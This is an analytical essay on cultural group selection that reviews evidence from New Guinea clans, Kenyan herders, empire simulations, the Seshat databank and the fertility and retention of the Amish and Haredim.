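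Business firms offer clearer examples of replacement. Richerson and colleagues describe the 19th-century synthetic dye industry, which British firms dominated at first. German firms persuaded provincial governments to pay for research chemists at universities, hired the chemists' students and set up the first industrial research laboratories. By 1900 German firms led the world market. After the Second World War, governments, universities and companies in Britain and the United States copied the German arrangement on a large scale.

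The German practice spread first because the firms that used it grew, and then because others imitated it. This took decades, compared with centuries for the New Guinea clans. It also involved much planning. The firms lobbied for the chemists because they expected to profit from them, and later imitators knew what they were copying.

### Local conditions or inherited norms

Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace questioned a large part of the evidence in *Demography and ecology drive variation in cooperation across human populations* (2011). Researchers who compare societies often visit only one community in each, so they can't tell whether a difference comes from the society's culture or from local conditions. Lamba and Mace instead visited 16 villages of one people, the Pahari Korwa of central India. Villagers took part in a public goods game, in which each player decides how much money to put into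 a shared pot, and in a distribution of salt, which is valuable there. Behavior varied about as much between these villages as it had between societies in earlier studies. Part of the variation was associated with age, social network size, village size and the number of adult sisters living in the village.

If villages within one ethnic group can vary this much, a difference between two villages from different groups is poor evidence that the groups have different norms. The Kenyan study largely avoids this problem because it sampled several clans from each ethnic group, and the clans differed less than the ethnic groups did. The four ethnic groups also live in similar environments, and their territories overlap. But the study measured what people said was right, while Lamba and Mace measured what people did with money and salt. Villages may agree on a norm and still follow it to different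 degrees, depending on who lives there.

Two other comparisons suggest that ecology is only part of the explanation. In one Tanzanian village, members of two peoples played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The Sukuma, herders and farmers who are expanding into new areas, made some of the highest average offers on record, while the Pimbwe made quite low ones. Richerson and colleagues link the difference to an elaborate Sukuma system of village government that the Pimbwe lack. Both groups lived in the same village, but newcomers and long-settled residents may differ in wealth and many other ways.

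The other comparison covered 47 cultural traits in 277 African societies. Customs of family and kinship largely followed a society's linguistic ancestry, and local vegetation influenced them less than it influenced how people made a living. So people inherit many norms from earlier generations of their society. Cultural group selection requires such inheritance, but norms could be inherited this way even if the societies had never competed.

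### Who designs the norms

Smith argues that people redesign norms to suit their own interests. If so, a useful norm can arise without a long history of groups failing. Members of a group often prosper or suffer together, so a rule that suits its designers may also suit everyone else in the group.

Merchants in medieval Genoa long relied on personal reputation to keep their trading partners honest. As their businesses grew, checking reputations took too much time, and they eventually adopted a formal legal system modeled on Roman law. Competition may have made the change more urgent, but the merchants themselves looked for a replacement and chose one. The Rendille's friendship with the Samburu fits Smith's account equally well.

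Raiding norms are harder to explain by self-interest. In one Turkana area, raids cause half of all deaths among adult men. Herders know the danger, and elders periodically try to negotiate peace with other peoples. Yet Turkana norms encourage raids on outsiders while forbidding raids on nearly a million fellow Turkana, most of whom any one herder will never meet. In one set of interviews, Turkana raiders condemned attacks on another Turkana territory even when their own territory would share in the plunder. Handley and Mathew argue that self-interest alone would not limit the ban to fellow Turkana, since peace with a neighbouring people would also save lives and open up pasture.

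Self-interest can explain more of this than Handley and Mathew allow. A herder who wants peace can't get it alone, because neither side can be sure that the other will keep a treaty, and young men may gain cattle or prestige from raids that their elders regret. Self-interest explains less well why the truce covers a group as large as the Turkana. Handley and Mathew also concede that their data can't separate two possibilities. Group selection may have shaped these norms directly, or it may have shaped human psychology long ago, so that people now tend to invent norms that favour their own group.

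Smith's account is compatible with group selection. People can design norms deliberately and still be wrong about which will last, so competition between groups may determine which of the designed norms survive. The dispute is over how much of a norm's usefulness comes from its design and how much from later competition, which nobody has yet measured in the field.

Whichever explanation is right, the Turkana norm protects a very large number of people from each other but also leads many of them to kill and die in raids on their neighbours. Its success in holding the Turkana together is not a reason to favour the raids.

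### When cultural distance gets in the way

Whether a high cultural *F*ST favours cooperation also depends on what people do together. It favours cooperation among the Kenyan herders if their dealings resemble a dilemma in which cooperation benefits everyone but is risky for each person who cooperates. In trade, a high *F*ST can hinder cooperation, as Beheim and Bell showed for people in specialised roles.

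Suppose that half of a population fish and half farm, and that people benefit only from exchanges between a fisher and a farmer in the same village. If every village has equal numbers of both, half of all random meetings lead to a trade. If the villages are split 80 to 20 in opposite directions, which gives an *F*ST of 0.36, only 32% do. At an *F*ST of 1, each village has only one occupation and nobody trades. As villages differ more in occupation, people benefit less from trade, and selection for a useful mix of occupations is weaker.

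*F*ST values are also hard to compare across norms, because they depend on how common each norm is. A norm that is just beginning to spread will have a low *F*ST between two equally large groups, even if all its followers live in one of them. If only 10% of the combined population follows the norm, for example, the *F*ST can't exceed 0.11. Beheim and Bell recommend that researchers report how common a norm is and what people gain or lose by following it, alongside the *F*ST.

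Their model could also help explain conflicting findings on diversity. Some studies have linked ethnic diversity in neighbourhoods to lower trust, while others have linked immigration to higher wages and more innovation in cities. Mixing can make it harder for cooperators to find each other and easier for people with different skills to do so. The findings are correlations, and richer cities also attract more immigrants, so they don't confirm the model. A better test would be to look for communities where people prefer partners from outside their own group. Beheim and Bell predict that well-designed studies should find them where the two groups have different things to offer.

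## Historical databases and simulated empires

Turchin complained that wars in New Guinea rarely replaced one people with another. Empires did this repeatedly, so he and his colleagues turned to them for evidence that competition between groups can shape norms. They wanted to explain ultrasociality, people's ability to cooperate in societies of millions of strangers. An empire of many peoples runs better if its officials are trained professionals, its provinces support the centre and its people trust members of other ethnic groups. But each of these norms puts somebody at a disadvantage. A people that trusts outsiders, for example, is vulnerable to one that helps only its own. Turchin argues that such norms decay from within unless societies that keep them go on destroying societies that have lost them.

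### A simulated Old World

*War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) turns this argument into a simulation of Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. The simulation divides the land into squares of 100 by 100 km, of which 2,647 are farmland by the end. Each farmed square holds one community, which starts as an independent state. The simulation excludes deserts and steppe from the fighting.

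Each community has a list of ultrasocial traits, which are either present or absent, and a similar list of military technologies. The traits stand for any costly norm or institution that helps to hold a large state together. The simulation repeats these steps:

- Communities gain and lose ultrasocial traits by chance, and are far more likely to lose them. If a loss is 20 times as likely as a gain, only about 5% of the possible traits would be present in the long run without war.
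- Military technology spreads from neighbour to neighbour. Communities on the edge of the steppe have all of it from the beginning, and no community ever loses it.
- Each square on a border gets one chance a year to attack in a random direction. Coastal squares can also attack across the sea.
- If the attack succeeds, the attacker's state annexes the square. The conquered community may then also take over the attacker's whole list of ultrasocial traits. This is more likely if the attacker has more military technology, and less likely in the mountains.
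- States can collapse into single squares. The risk rises with a state's size and falls with its average number of traits.

Turchin and colleagues call the replacement of traits "ethnocide". The term can represent religious conversion, a new educated class, expulsion or genocide, which all change the map of norms in the same way but affect the people who live there very differently.

The result of an attack depends on the power of the two states:

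- attacker's power = 1 + β*US*
- defender's power = 1 + β*US* + γ*E*

*S* is the number of squares in the state, *U* is the average number of traits per community, and *E* is the elevation of the defending square in kilometres. β and γ set how much traits and elevation matter. The chance of success is the attacker's power minus the defender's, divided by their sum, and a weaker attacker always fails.

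Suppose that β is 1 and γ is 4. A state of 12 squares with an average of four traits has a power of 49, and a state of the same size with an average of one trait has a power of 13. The first state has a 58% chance of taking a lowland square from the second, but only a 32% chance if the square is 3 km high. A state of 48 squares with an average of one trait would also have a power of 49, so size can make up for weak institutions in battle, though not for long, because a large state with few traits is likely to collapse.

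A conquered community is equally likely to copy its conqueror whether the conqueror has an ultrasocial trait or lacks it. These traits therefore spread only because states that have more of them win more often, and they spread fastest where military technology makes victory decisive.

To test the simulation, Turchin and colleagues used historical atlases to map every state larger than about 100,000 km², roughly the area of South Korea, at 100-year intervals. They counted how often each square belonged to such a state in each of three eras and compared the counts with the average of 20 simulated runs. The table gives the share of the variation that each version of the simulation explains.

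| Version | 1500–500 BCE | 500 BCE–500 CE | 500–1500 CE | All eras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | 56% | 65% | 47% | 65% |
| Mountains have no effect | 31% | 46% | 35% | 48% |
| Military technology has no effect on ethnocide | 8% | 8% | 2% | 16% |
| Military technology starts in random places | 3% | 11% | 0% | 17% |

In the full simulation, large states first appear in Mesopotamia, Egypt and northern China, as they did in history. They appear later in the central Mediterranean, western Europe, northern India and southern China, and later still in northern and eastern Europe, Japan and Southeast Asia. Without the influence of the steppe, almost all of this agreement with history disappears.

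### What a good fit proves

The simulation's designers placed the military technology near the steppe, so the appearance of large states there was not a discovery. They had good historical reasons, since chariots, mounted archery and heavy cavalry did spread from that region. But Turchin already knew the pattern he was trying to reproduce, having reported in *Warfare and the Evolution of Social Complexity* (2010) that more than 90% of the largest historical empires arose on steppe frontiers. The designers also used the historical spread of farming as an input. An early simulated empire in Mesopotamia, where farming was old and the steppe was close, is partly a product of these choices.

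Geography alone explains much of the pattern. In a separate statistical analysis, Turchin and colleagues found that distance from the steppe, the long-term presence of farming, and elevation accounted for 42% of the variation in how often squares had belonged to large states.

The simulation itself generated the states, their borders and the winners of their wars. The fit shows that a few simple rules are enough to turn the inputs into roughly the right map. The failed versions show that these rules need the steppe, but other rules might do as well or better. The 7,941 data points also make the test look stricter than it was, because neighbouring squares usually belonged to the same empire and so are not independent evidence.

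In a discussion of the paper on his website, Turchin accepted many mismatches. One reader noticed that simulated regions tend to stay in large states once they join one, whereas medieval Germany, Poland and Russia broke up into small principalities. Turchin agreed and suggested that the heartlands of fallen empires resist new attempts at state-building, an effect the simulation leaves out.

A more serious problem for the theory is that nobody observed the ultrasocial traits, which appear only in the simulation. The atlases record who held which land, so a rival explanation that produced the same map without those traits would fit the evidence equally well.

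### Empires without norms

Bennett (2022), in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World*, offers such an explanation. His simulation covers the same 3,000 years and explains 73% of the spatial variation with equally competent states. Each state has many farmers and a small class of warriors, and it can expand only as far as it can supply an army. When it can expand no further, the warriors keep multiplying. Once they reach 85% of the number that any one region can support, they start a civil war that splits the state in two. States spread through these splits because each new state has its own centre, from which it can reach land that the old state couldn't.

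In Bennett's simulation, nomads north of the Black and Caspian Seas acquire cavalry around 1000 BCE, and cavalry takes about 500 years to spread across the steppe. States within the nomads' reach respond by learning to supply armies farther from home, and the neighbours of those states have to keep up. Without the nomads, very large states never form. Bennett also tried letting military efficiency improve everywhere at once, at a rate that depended on total population. The states then became equally strong, and none grew to dominate the others.

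Both simulations need war from the steppe, but only the first needs norms. Bennett concludes that trade, forms of government and ideology played "apparently secondary roles" in where large states formed. This may go too far, because an army that can fight twice as far from home needs officers who obey orders and quartermasters who don't steal the grain, and such obedience and honesty are partly norms. Bennett represents military efficiency by a single number, which may include much of what Turchin means by ultrasocial traits, though we can't determine how much from the maps.

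Bennett also criticises the 2013 simulation for starting the military threat along the whole steppe at once in 1500 BCE, and for filling the map with thousands of tiny, short-lived states that don't appear in the historical record. The simulation also fails to reproduce the sudden growth of the largest states around 600 BCE, when they quadrupled in size within 200 years.

His own simulation does better on these points, but it relies on more inputs set by hand. He chose the places and dates of the first states, the dates when new regions became productive, and the efficiency of transport by sea and camel. He also required that nomads be able to threaten 6 million people before they unite, a threshold he chose so that the first confederation would appear at the right time. When he delayed the use of camels by 300 years, states expanded more slowly into Europe and India. With this many choices,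 a fit of 73% isn't clearly stronger evidence than a fit of 65% with fewer choices.

### Old farmland and the edge of the steppe

Neither simulation compares war with other possible reasons why large states formed where they did. Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2020) made this comparison statistically in *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe*, using the same maps of large states. For each square, they considered how long people had farmed there, how productive the land could be, how rugged it was, and how far it lay from the steppe and from the empires that existed in 1500 BCE. They also corrected for the similarity of neighbouring squares.

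Large states were more common where farming was older and the steppe was closer. Each effect was stronger where the other was present, which makes sense if competition can only select among institutions that people have had time to invent. The best statistical model explained 58% of the variation. The potential productivity of the land had no detectable effect, which counts against the popular idea that naturally fertile regions were destined to produce empires.

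Ruggedness had no detectable effect either. This seems at odds with the 2013 simulation, which fitted much worse without mountains, but the simulation used each square's elevation, while the later study used how much the altitude varied within a square.

When Currie and colleagues added distance from the first empires as a predictor, it had the largest standardised effect, at 0.34, compared with 0.21 for the duration of farming and 0.16 for distance from the steppe. Part of the pattern may therefore reflect where the earliest empires happened to start. The effect of the steppe weakened but didn't disappear. They consider this a demanding test, because the locations of the first empires come partly from the same data they were trying to explain.

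Distance from the steppe is a stand-in for war, so anything else that declines with that distance, perhaps contact along overland trade routes, could produce the same result. Geography may also matter for reasons that have little to do with nomads. *Spread of the cycles* attributes China's early unity to a single core of very productive land in the north, and Europe's long division to the barriers between its productive regions.

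The Americas pose a further problem, because large states arose there without cavalry. Turchin replied in 2013 that a test would need a different measure of war, and that whether farming or competition explained more was still an open question.

### Coding the past

Researchers can look for an answer in Seshat: Global History Databank, a collection of standardised information about past, mostly pre-industrial societies. Its creators chose 35 areas across ten world regions. In each region, they included at least one area where complex societies arose early, one where they arose late and one in between. This keeps famous empires from dominating the sample. The version that Turchin and his colleagues analysed in 2022 has more than 100 variables for 373 societies between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE.

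Much of the coding consists of simple questions, such as whether a society had roads, markets, canals or a postal service. Researchers then combine the answers into broader measures. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, used three measures of complexity:

- scale, which combines a state's population, its territory and the size of its largest settlement
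- hierarchy, the average number of levels in its administration, army and settlements
- government, which combines 11 signs of specialised administration

The researchers tested 17 possible causes, including irrigation, trade, class divisions, human sacrifice, religion, farming and war, in all 131,072 possible combinations. For each combination, they asked whether conditions in one century helped to predict a society's complexity in the next, after accounting for how complex it already was. Cavalry, for example, should improve the prediction if it regularly arrives a century before government expands, but not if the two merely rise together.

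The best predictor was the spread of iron and cavalry. A broader measure of military technology also predicted all three kinds of complexity, as did farming productivity and the time since people had adopted farming. The other candidates had weak or inconsistent effects.

Turchin and colleagues again use military technology as a proxy for war, arguing that people pay for expensive armour and walls when their neighbours threaten them. They report a correlation above 0.9 between this proxy and a separate measure of the intensity of war. *Rise of the war machines* (2021), another study based on Seshat, found that military technology followed world population, connections between regions, iron-working and horse riding, and that the size and government of individual states played no major role. This makes it less likely that the proxy simply reflects the ability of large, well-run states to afford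 better weapons.

The result for farming is harder to interpret. The 2022 study used actual harvests, which large states can raise by organising irrigation or spreading better techniques. Currie and colleagues avoided this problem by using the potential productivity of the land. Bennett estimates that land inside large states supported about three times as many people as farmland outside them, so the effect of states on farming could be strong. The one-century delay between cause and effect helps to separate this effect from that of farming on states, but only if the coders dated both changes correctly.

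Even if war did cause complexity, it may not have done so through group selection. A ruler who sees cavalry on the border may raise taxes and hire officials before any state has fallen. That would be deliberate reform, as in Smith's account of how people redesign their norms, but it would leave the same pattern in the database as group selection. To tell them apart, researchers would need to record which states disappeared, who replaced them and whose institutions survived.

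### Did moralising gods come first?

Researchers used the same database for a much-discussed test of whether a belief can make a society grow. According to the Big Gods hypothesis, people cooperate better with strangers if they believe in powerful gods who watch everyone and punish wrongdoing, so groups with such gods should have grown larger than groups without them. If so, belief in these gods should appear before or during the growth of large societies, rather than long afterward.

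Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026) recount the dispute over moralising gods in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*. In 2019, several of Seshat's creators and their co-authors reported in *Nature* that complex societies came first and moralising gods later, which seemed to rule out belief in such gods as a cause of growth. Beheim and colleagues then showed that most of the relevant data points were missing, and that the 2019 analysis had treated the missing data as evidence that the gods were absent. When the critics used only the observed data, or filled the gaps by standard statistical methods, the order reversed. The *Nature* paper was retracted in 2021.

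Suppose a society grows large in its fifth century and starts to write in its seventh, and its first texts mention a god who punishes liars. Nobody knows what its people believed in the first six centuries. If a researcher enters "absent" for those centuries, the data will show the god appearing two centuries after the growth. If the researcher enters "unknown", the case can't show which came first. Because small societies were less likely to leave texts, coding missing evidence as absence makes moralising gods look like a product of large societies almost everywhere.

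The reversed result did not establish the Big Gods hypothesis either, since it depended on the few early societies with usable records or on assumptions about the rest. In *Explaining the rise of moralizing religions* (2022), Seshat researchers Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues later concluded that war between groups, supported by the available resources, had encouraged both complex societies and moralising religions. On this account, the two occur together because they share causes, and neither directly produced the other. The broader 2022 study of complexity also found no consistent support for the idea that moralising religion made societies more complex.

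The 2019 claim was that belief follows growth, and the critics' reanalysis suggested the reverse. The later work supports neither direction. It is compatible with a version of group selection in which armies spread a religion to conquered peoples, even though the religion did not help them win. It is also compatible with frightened people turning to stern gods in wartime, which would involve no selection between groups. The later analyses handle missing data more carefully, but they come from the same database and many of the same researchers.

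Reliance on a single source of data is a wider problem. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos reviewed 127 works in cliodynamics, the mathematical study of history that Turchin founded. Turchin wrote or co-wrote 34.6% of them, and 29.9% engage with Seshat. The review also describes 2026 criticism of his book *The Great Holocene Transformation* (2025) by archaeologists, economists and scholars of early states, who question whether patterns across a sample of societies can support his conclusions about causes. Others doubt that coders can define the main variables consistently across such different societies.

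In *Social complexity promotes cooperation and functional integration in large-scale societies*, Sandeford, Turchin and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for complexity that puts less weight on war. They argue that people in dense populations meet too many others to rely on knowing them personally, so they need institutional rules. In their model, territory grows with population to the power of 5/6, and complexity with population to the power of 1/6. A society with a million times as many people should have 100,000 times as much land, ten times the population density and ten times the complexity. Data on hundreds of past societies support these predictions. If the explanation is right, a society may need complex institutions to live at high density, even if competition later decides which societies survive.

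### What conquest appears to have favoured

The evidence best supports the claim that competition favors larger societies. Very large states depend on military pressure in both simulations, and military technology predicts later scale in Seshat. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* also reports that increases in political complexity have been more common than decreases. But an advantage in conquest doesn't make a state last. In Bennett's simulation, all the largest empires eventually collapse from within. After 500 CE, the simulation also produces fewer and larger states than Europe and South Asia actually had.

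Hierarchy has nearly as much support, because the same conditions predicted it in the 2022 analysis. The dispute is over whom hierarchy served. More levels of command may help a state coordinate an army, but they also give the people at the top more power to protect their position. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* notes that large groups, political hierarchy and high wealth inequality often occur together, though not always. Success in war would explain why hierarchical states spread, but it would not mean that most of their subjects were better off.

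The case for discipline and solidarity is more indirect. Turchin and colleagues treat investment in armour and fortifications as a sign that people are cooperating against a threat. But forced labourers can also build walls, and conscripts can carry good weapons. The researchers infer loyalty and obedience from military success, which is what those values are supposed to explain.

Turchin also believes that competition eventually favoured limits on rulers. He points to the religions that spread in the first millennium BCE and taught that kings should promote the public good, and he argues that elites become selfish and despotic when no rival threatens them. Limits on rulers are the most attractive item on the list, but the evidence for them is the weakest. The 2013 simulation doesn't distinguish such limits from any other ultrasocial trait, and the later analyses don't support moralising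 religion as a cause of complexity. Bennett finds little evidence that states of the period could hold off crises for long by restraining competition among their elites. A ruler could also accept religious duties towards his own subjects while treating foreigners as he pleased.

There is no clear sign that conquest made societies more merciful to their enemies. Basava (2025) compared 73 societies in *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* and found that the more complex ones were neither much more nor much less likely to kill enemies indiscriminately. Cultural distance may matter more. In his 2010 study of conquered cities, Turchin found that genocide was about ten times as frequent in wars on the steppe frontier as in wars between culturally similar groups. He also credits that frontier with producing the most cooperative states.

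Peter Richerson suggested to Turchin that peacemakers are as much a creative force as war, because they invent the institutions that let more people live together safely. Turchin agreed, but said these institutions would collapse without competition between societies. He added that the competition need not be violent, and that preventing war is "quite doable". His historical evidence can't show whether peaceful competition would be enough to sustain the institutions, because almost all its measures of competition are measures of war.

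## Birth rates, retention and selection in peaceful societies

When a group's norms spread through births alone, without conquest or imitation, its growth depends on two numbers:

growth per generation = (surviving children per woman ÷ 2) × retention

Retention is the share of children raised in the group who stay as adults. Halving the number of children accounts for each child having two parents.

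### Why it matters who stays

Suppose a group makes up 0.1% of a population. Its women have six children each, and 85% of the children stay, so the group multiplies by 3 × 0.85 = 2.55 each generation. Women in the rest of the population have 1.6 children each, so without newcomers the rest would shrink to 0.8 of its size each generation. People who leave the group join the rest and have children at its lower rate, and nobody joins the group from outside. The table compares this group with one that keeps only half of its children.

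| Generation | Group's share, 85% retention | Group's share, 50% retention |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 23% | 2.2% |
| 6 | 45% | 3.8% |
| 7 | 64% | 6.5% |
| Long run | 80% | 32% |

With 85% retention, the group becomes the majority in the seventh generation, after a little less than two centuries. With 50% retention, it never becomes the majority, even though its women still have almost four times as many children as other women. Its share of the population levels off because the people who leave it add to the rest of the population, which eventually grows as fast as the group.

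If *n* is half the number of children per woman in the group, *m* is the same figure elsewhere, and *R* is retention, then the group's long-run share of the population is (*nR* − *m*)/(*n* − *m*), as long as *nR* is greater than *m*. In the example, the group needs retention above 63% to become a majority and above 27% to increase its share at all.

The birth rate has more effect on how quickly a group becomes the majority. With four children per woman and 85% retention, the group still does, but not until the tenth generation.

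### The Amish and the Haredim

The figures in the example are close to those of the Amish, a Christian people of German and Swiss descent who restrict their use of modern technology. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) puts their number at 421,200, about 0.1% of the people in the United States and Canada. It gives their retention as 85% or more.

*Amish fertility in the United States* (Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, 2025) estimated the Amish birth rate in two ways. The researchers searched a large government survey for speakers of Pennsylvania Dutch, the German dialect of most Amish communities, and compiled directories that the Amish print for their own use. Both methods gave just over six children per woman. Very few outsiders join the Amish, and Cory Anderson told Penn State that he and his colleagues had found only 154 converts over the past 70 or 80 years.

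The Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, are a much larger share of Israel's population. Regev and Miletzky (2026), in *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*, count 1.31 million, or 12.9% of Israelis. Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*, count 1.45 million, or 14.3%. The gap shows how hard it is to count a group that has no membership list. Regev and Miletzky identify Haredim with an algorithm that uses school and residence records.

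| | Amish | Haredim in Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Children per woman | just over 6 | 6.2 to 6.5 |
| Retention | 85% or more | about 87% |
| Children per woman in the surrounding population | about 1.7 | 2.2 to 2.3 (other Jews) |
| Growth per generation, from the formula | about 2.6 times | 2.7 to 2.8 times |

The Haredim also gain members from outside. Regev and Miletzky estimate that 13.5% of young Haredim leave and 1.5% of other young Jews join. Other young Jews outnumber young Haredim by almost three to one, so the newcomers replace roughly three in ten of the leavers.

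Growth may be slowing in both groups. The Haredi birth rate fell from 7.3 children per woman in 2003 to 6.2 in 2023. The Amish population grew by 32% between 2017 and 2026, a rate that would double it in about 22 years. In the last year of that period it grew by 2.5%, which would double it in 28 years. A single year's figure is weak evidence, though, because the count relies on directories, newsletters and local informants.

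Neither the Amish nor Haredi Jews would do well in models where groups compete through war. The Amish refuse to fight, and only 2,560 Haredi men entered military service in 2024. Both groups live in states that other people defend, so norms that would cause a group to lose a war can still spread.

Both groups also benefit from the societies around them in other ways. The Amish rely on outside markets and hospitals. Many Haredi men study religious texts full time instead of working, and Haredi households pay a third as much in income tax, social security and health insurance as other Israeli households. Cahaner and Malach think increased state support probably explains the rapid recent growth in the number of these students. A minority can live this way more easily than a majority could, because a majority would have few other taxpayers to rely on. The example assumes that a group's birth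 rate and retention stay the same as it grows from 0.1% of the population to 64%, which is doubtful for both peoples.

### Inherited reasons to stay

The example also treats all children in the group as equally likely to leave. Rowthorn (2011), in *Religion, fertility and genes*, assumes instead that people who carry a certain gene are more likely than others to become or remain religious, and that culture alone determines how many children people have. According to *Models of Cultural Niche Construction with Selection and Assortative Mating*, in his model believers marry only believers, and a person's probability of switching between belief and non-belief depends on whether they carry the gene.

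If a gene makes people more likely to stay in their group, losing the least committed members raises retention in later generations. Suppose that half of a group's children carry the gene at first, and that 95% of carriers stay but only 75% of the others do. Retention starts at 85%. Because carriers are more likely to stay, they make up a larger share of each new generation, and retention reaches 92% after seven generations.

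Collins explains in *Heritability of religion and fertility* that people who leave a religious group make it smaller but spread the gene that predisposes people to religion outside it, so the gene may come to dominate the population anyway. Live Science's *Predisposition for Religion Can Spread Quickly* reports the model's prediction that groups with birth rates as high as the Haredim's would make up half of the wider population within ten generations.

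It is unclear what such a gene would do in people who aren't religious. Earlier research had linked a predisposition to religion with conservatism, obedience to authority and a liking for ritual, but Rowthorn acknowledged he could only speculate about this, according to *Model predicts 'religiosity gene' will dominate society* (2011). His argument doesn't strictly need a gene, because any trait that children get from their parents and that makes them more likely to stay would have much the same effect inside the group.

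Recent Haredi history doesn't show retention rising in this way. Tercatin's *Study finds growing numbers leaving Haredi community, but many staying religious* reports on research by Out for Change, an Israeli organisation that helps people who leave. About 13% of people born between 1957 and 1961 who grew up Haredi no longer identify as Haredi. The figure is around 7.5% for those born over the next two decades, whose communities had become more closed, and 12.5% for those born between 1997 and 2001. If selection for staying is at work, changes in how easy it is to leave have had a much larger effect over these forty years.

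### How the forecasts have done

The political scientist Eric Kaufmann applied this reasoning to much of the world in *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?*, arguing that the high birth rates of strict religious groups would eventually reverse the decline of religion. The book has chapters on American fundamentalists, Islamists, Europe and the Haredim. It is too early to judge a forecast this broad, but researchers have published more specific ones for the Haredim and the Amish.

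Forecasts of Amish population growth have been fairly accurate so far. In 2012, researchers at Ohio State University counted nearly 250,000 Amish and expected more than a million by around 2050, according to Blackwell's *Amish report staggering growth in Midwest*. Growth at a constant rate towards that figure would have produced about 417,000 by 2026, and Elizabethtown College's estimate is slightly higher. At the average growth rate since 2017, the Amish would reach a million in about 2054.

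Forecasters of the Haredi population have repeatedly lowered their figures. Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics once projected that Haredim would be half of the country's Jews by 2059. Weinreb and Blass (2018), in *Trends in Religiosity Among the Jewish Population in Israel*, objected that this ignored people who become more or less religious. Using school enrolments, they estimated 35% instead, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Haredi population projections to be less than previous estimates*. Regev and Miletzky now expect Haredim to be between 18% and 23% of all Israelis in 2065, or roughly 24% to 30% of Jews. The official projection they criticise is 32% of all Israelis.

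Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference over such long periods. The Israel Democracy Institute found that counting people who join and leave lowers the projected number of Haredim in 2067 from 6.78 million to 5.86 million. In Regev and Miletzky's projections, an average of 5 children per woman instead of 6.2 lowers the number in 2065 from 5.1 million to 3.8 million.

Even a short-term forecast can be hard to check. JNS's *The future of Israel's haredi population* reports an Israel Democracy Institute forecast that 14% of Israelis would be Haredi in 2024. The forecast looks about right compared with the institute's 2025 count of 14.3%, but too high compared with Regev and Miletzky's count of 12.9%.

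### Hanson's cultural drift

In *Our Big Oops*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that differences in birth rates are the main remaining form of selection between cultures, but that they work too slowly to keep cultures healthy. He thinks cultural evolution needs a wide variety of cultures, strong selection among them, and change that is not too fast in either the cultures or their surroundings.

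On his account, the world met these conditions three hundred years ago. It had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that were reluctant to change, and war, famine and disease often destroyed the ones that adopted harmful norms. Since then, nations have absorbed the peasant cultures, and national elites have come to share a single world culture. Because of peace and wealth, cultures now rarely die. The world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who change norms for reasons unrelated to the culture's survival.

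Hanson calls the result cultural drift. The term covers both random change and a predictable return to habits that selection had once suppressed. He suggests that people are returning to forager ways, with more leisure, travel and democracy, and less war, work, religion and childbearing.

He doesn't think this is a problem for technology or business methods, since one firm can try something new and others can copy it if it works. A couple who want to marry at 20 and have six children face a harder task if their friends, employers and schools all expect something else. He therefore thinks that the whole culture has to change, and that only selection between cultures can reliably push it in a useful direction.

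In *Cultural Network Structure*, Hanson concedes that counting cultures is a sloppy way to measure variety, because people cluster at many scales. He prefers modularity, which is roughly how many more ties people have within their cluster than outside it. This is close to the amount of mixing between groups in earlier models.

Hanson expects the world's population and economy to peak and then decline, and innovation to stop. Small, insular, fertile groups such as the Amish and the Haredim would dominate within a few centuries. If 421,200 Amish doubled in number every 20 years, there would be almost 14 billion of them after 300 years. Hanson expects the groups that take over to grow rich and peaceful, form a world culture of their own and start to drift again.

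I doubt selection between cultures was ever as quick as Hanson's account requires. Clan wars in New Guinea would have needed about five centuries to spread a useful trait from 2% of groups to half. The high-fertility group in the example makes the same gain in about a century. Famine and disease may have worked faster than clan warfare, but Hanson gives no rates. The bigger change may be in what selection favours, since selection through birth rates favours large families and high retention whether or not a group is otherwise well run.

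### Would the fertile groups stay fertile?

Fertility norms can change within a generation or two, so forecasts over several centuries are unreliable. Arab women in Israel had more children than Haredi women for most of the 1970s, but the Arab average fell from 6.2 in 1973 to 2.6 in 2022. Extrapolating from the 1973 figure would have led to the wrong prediction about which group would grow faster. Haredi women averaged only 4.8 children in 1955.

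Even the Amish aren't fully insulated from the society around them. *How Long Until We're All Amish?* (2018) found that their birth rate rose and fell with the American average in the 2000s. Amish farms and businesses have to make money, and most Amish find it acceptable to space out births. Later results from Stone and colleagues are less clear. The birth rate of all Pennsylvania Dutch speakers rose and then fell between 2000 and 2021, but it rose in households without phones, which are probably stricter.

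Given that difference, Hanson could reply that he needs only some groups to hold out, and that the strictest have the most children. Among the Haredim, women in Hasidic communities average 7 children and women in Sephardic ones 5.3. If the two groups started at the same size and retained the same share of their children, there would be 2.3 times as many Hasidim after three generations. A falling average can therefore hide a growing core that isn't changing. But the core must also retain enough of its children to grow, and the strictest communities may not be the best at that.

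### Leavers and new subcultures

Low-fertility norms can also survive by recruiting. In the example with 50% retention, people with 1.6 children per woman make up two thirds of the population in the long run, because they keep attracting the children of people who have six. With 85% retention, recruitment is slower, but low-fertility people remain a fifth of the population. A liberal society that fertile groups' children want to join could last indefinitely this way.

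If many Haredim left their communities, the society they joined might change, because they would bring many of their old norms with them. Out for Change found that two thirds of former Haredim still call themselves religious or traditional-religious, and fewer than one in five are secular.

New subcultures might restore some of the variety that Hanson thinks the world has lost. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay that followed an interview with him, considers whether governments could encourage unusual communities. But children of such communities join the mainstream unless the community is very insular, so a more open subculture has low retention and has to replace its members every generation. Most people, however, strongly dislike insular communities that they regard as cults.

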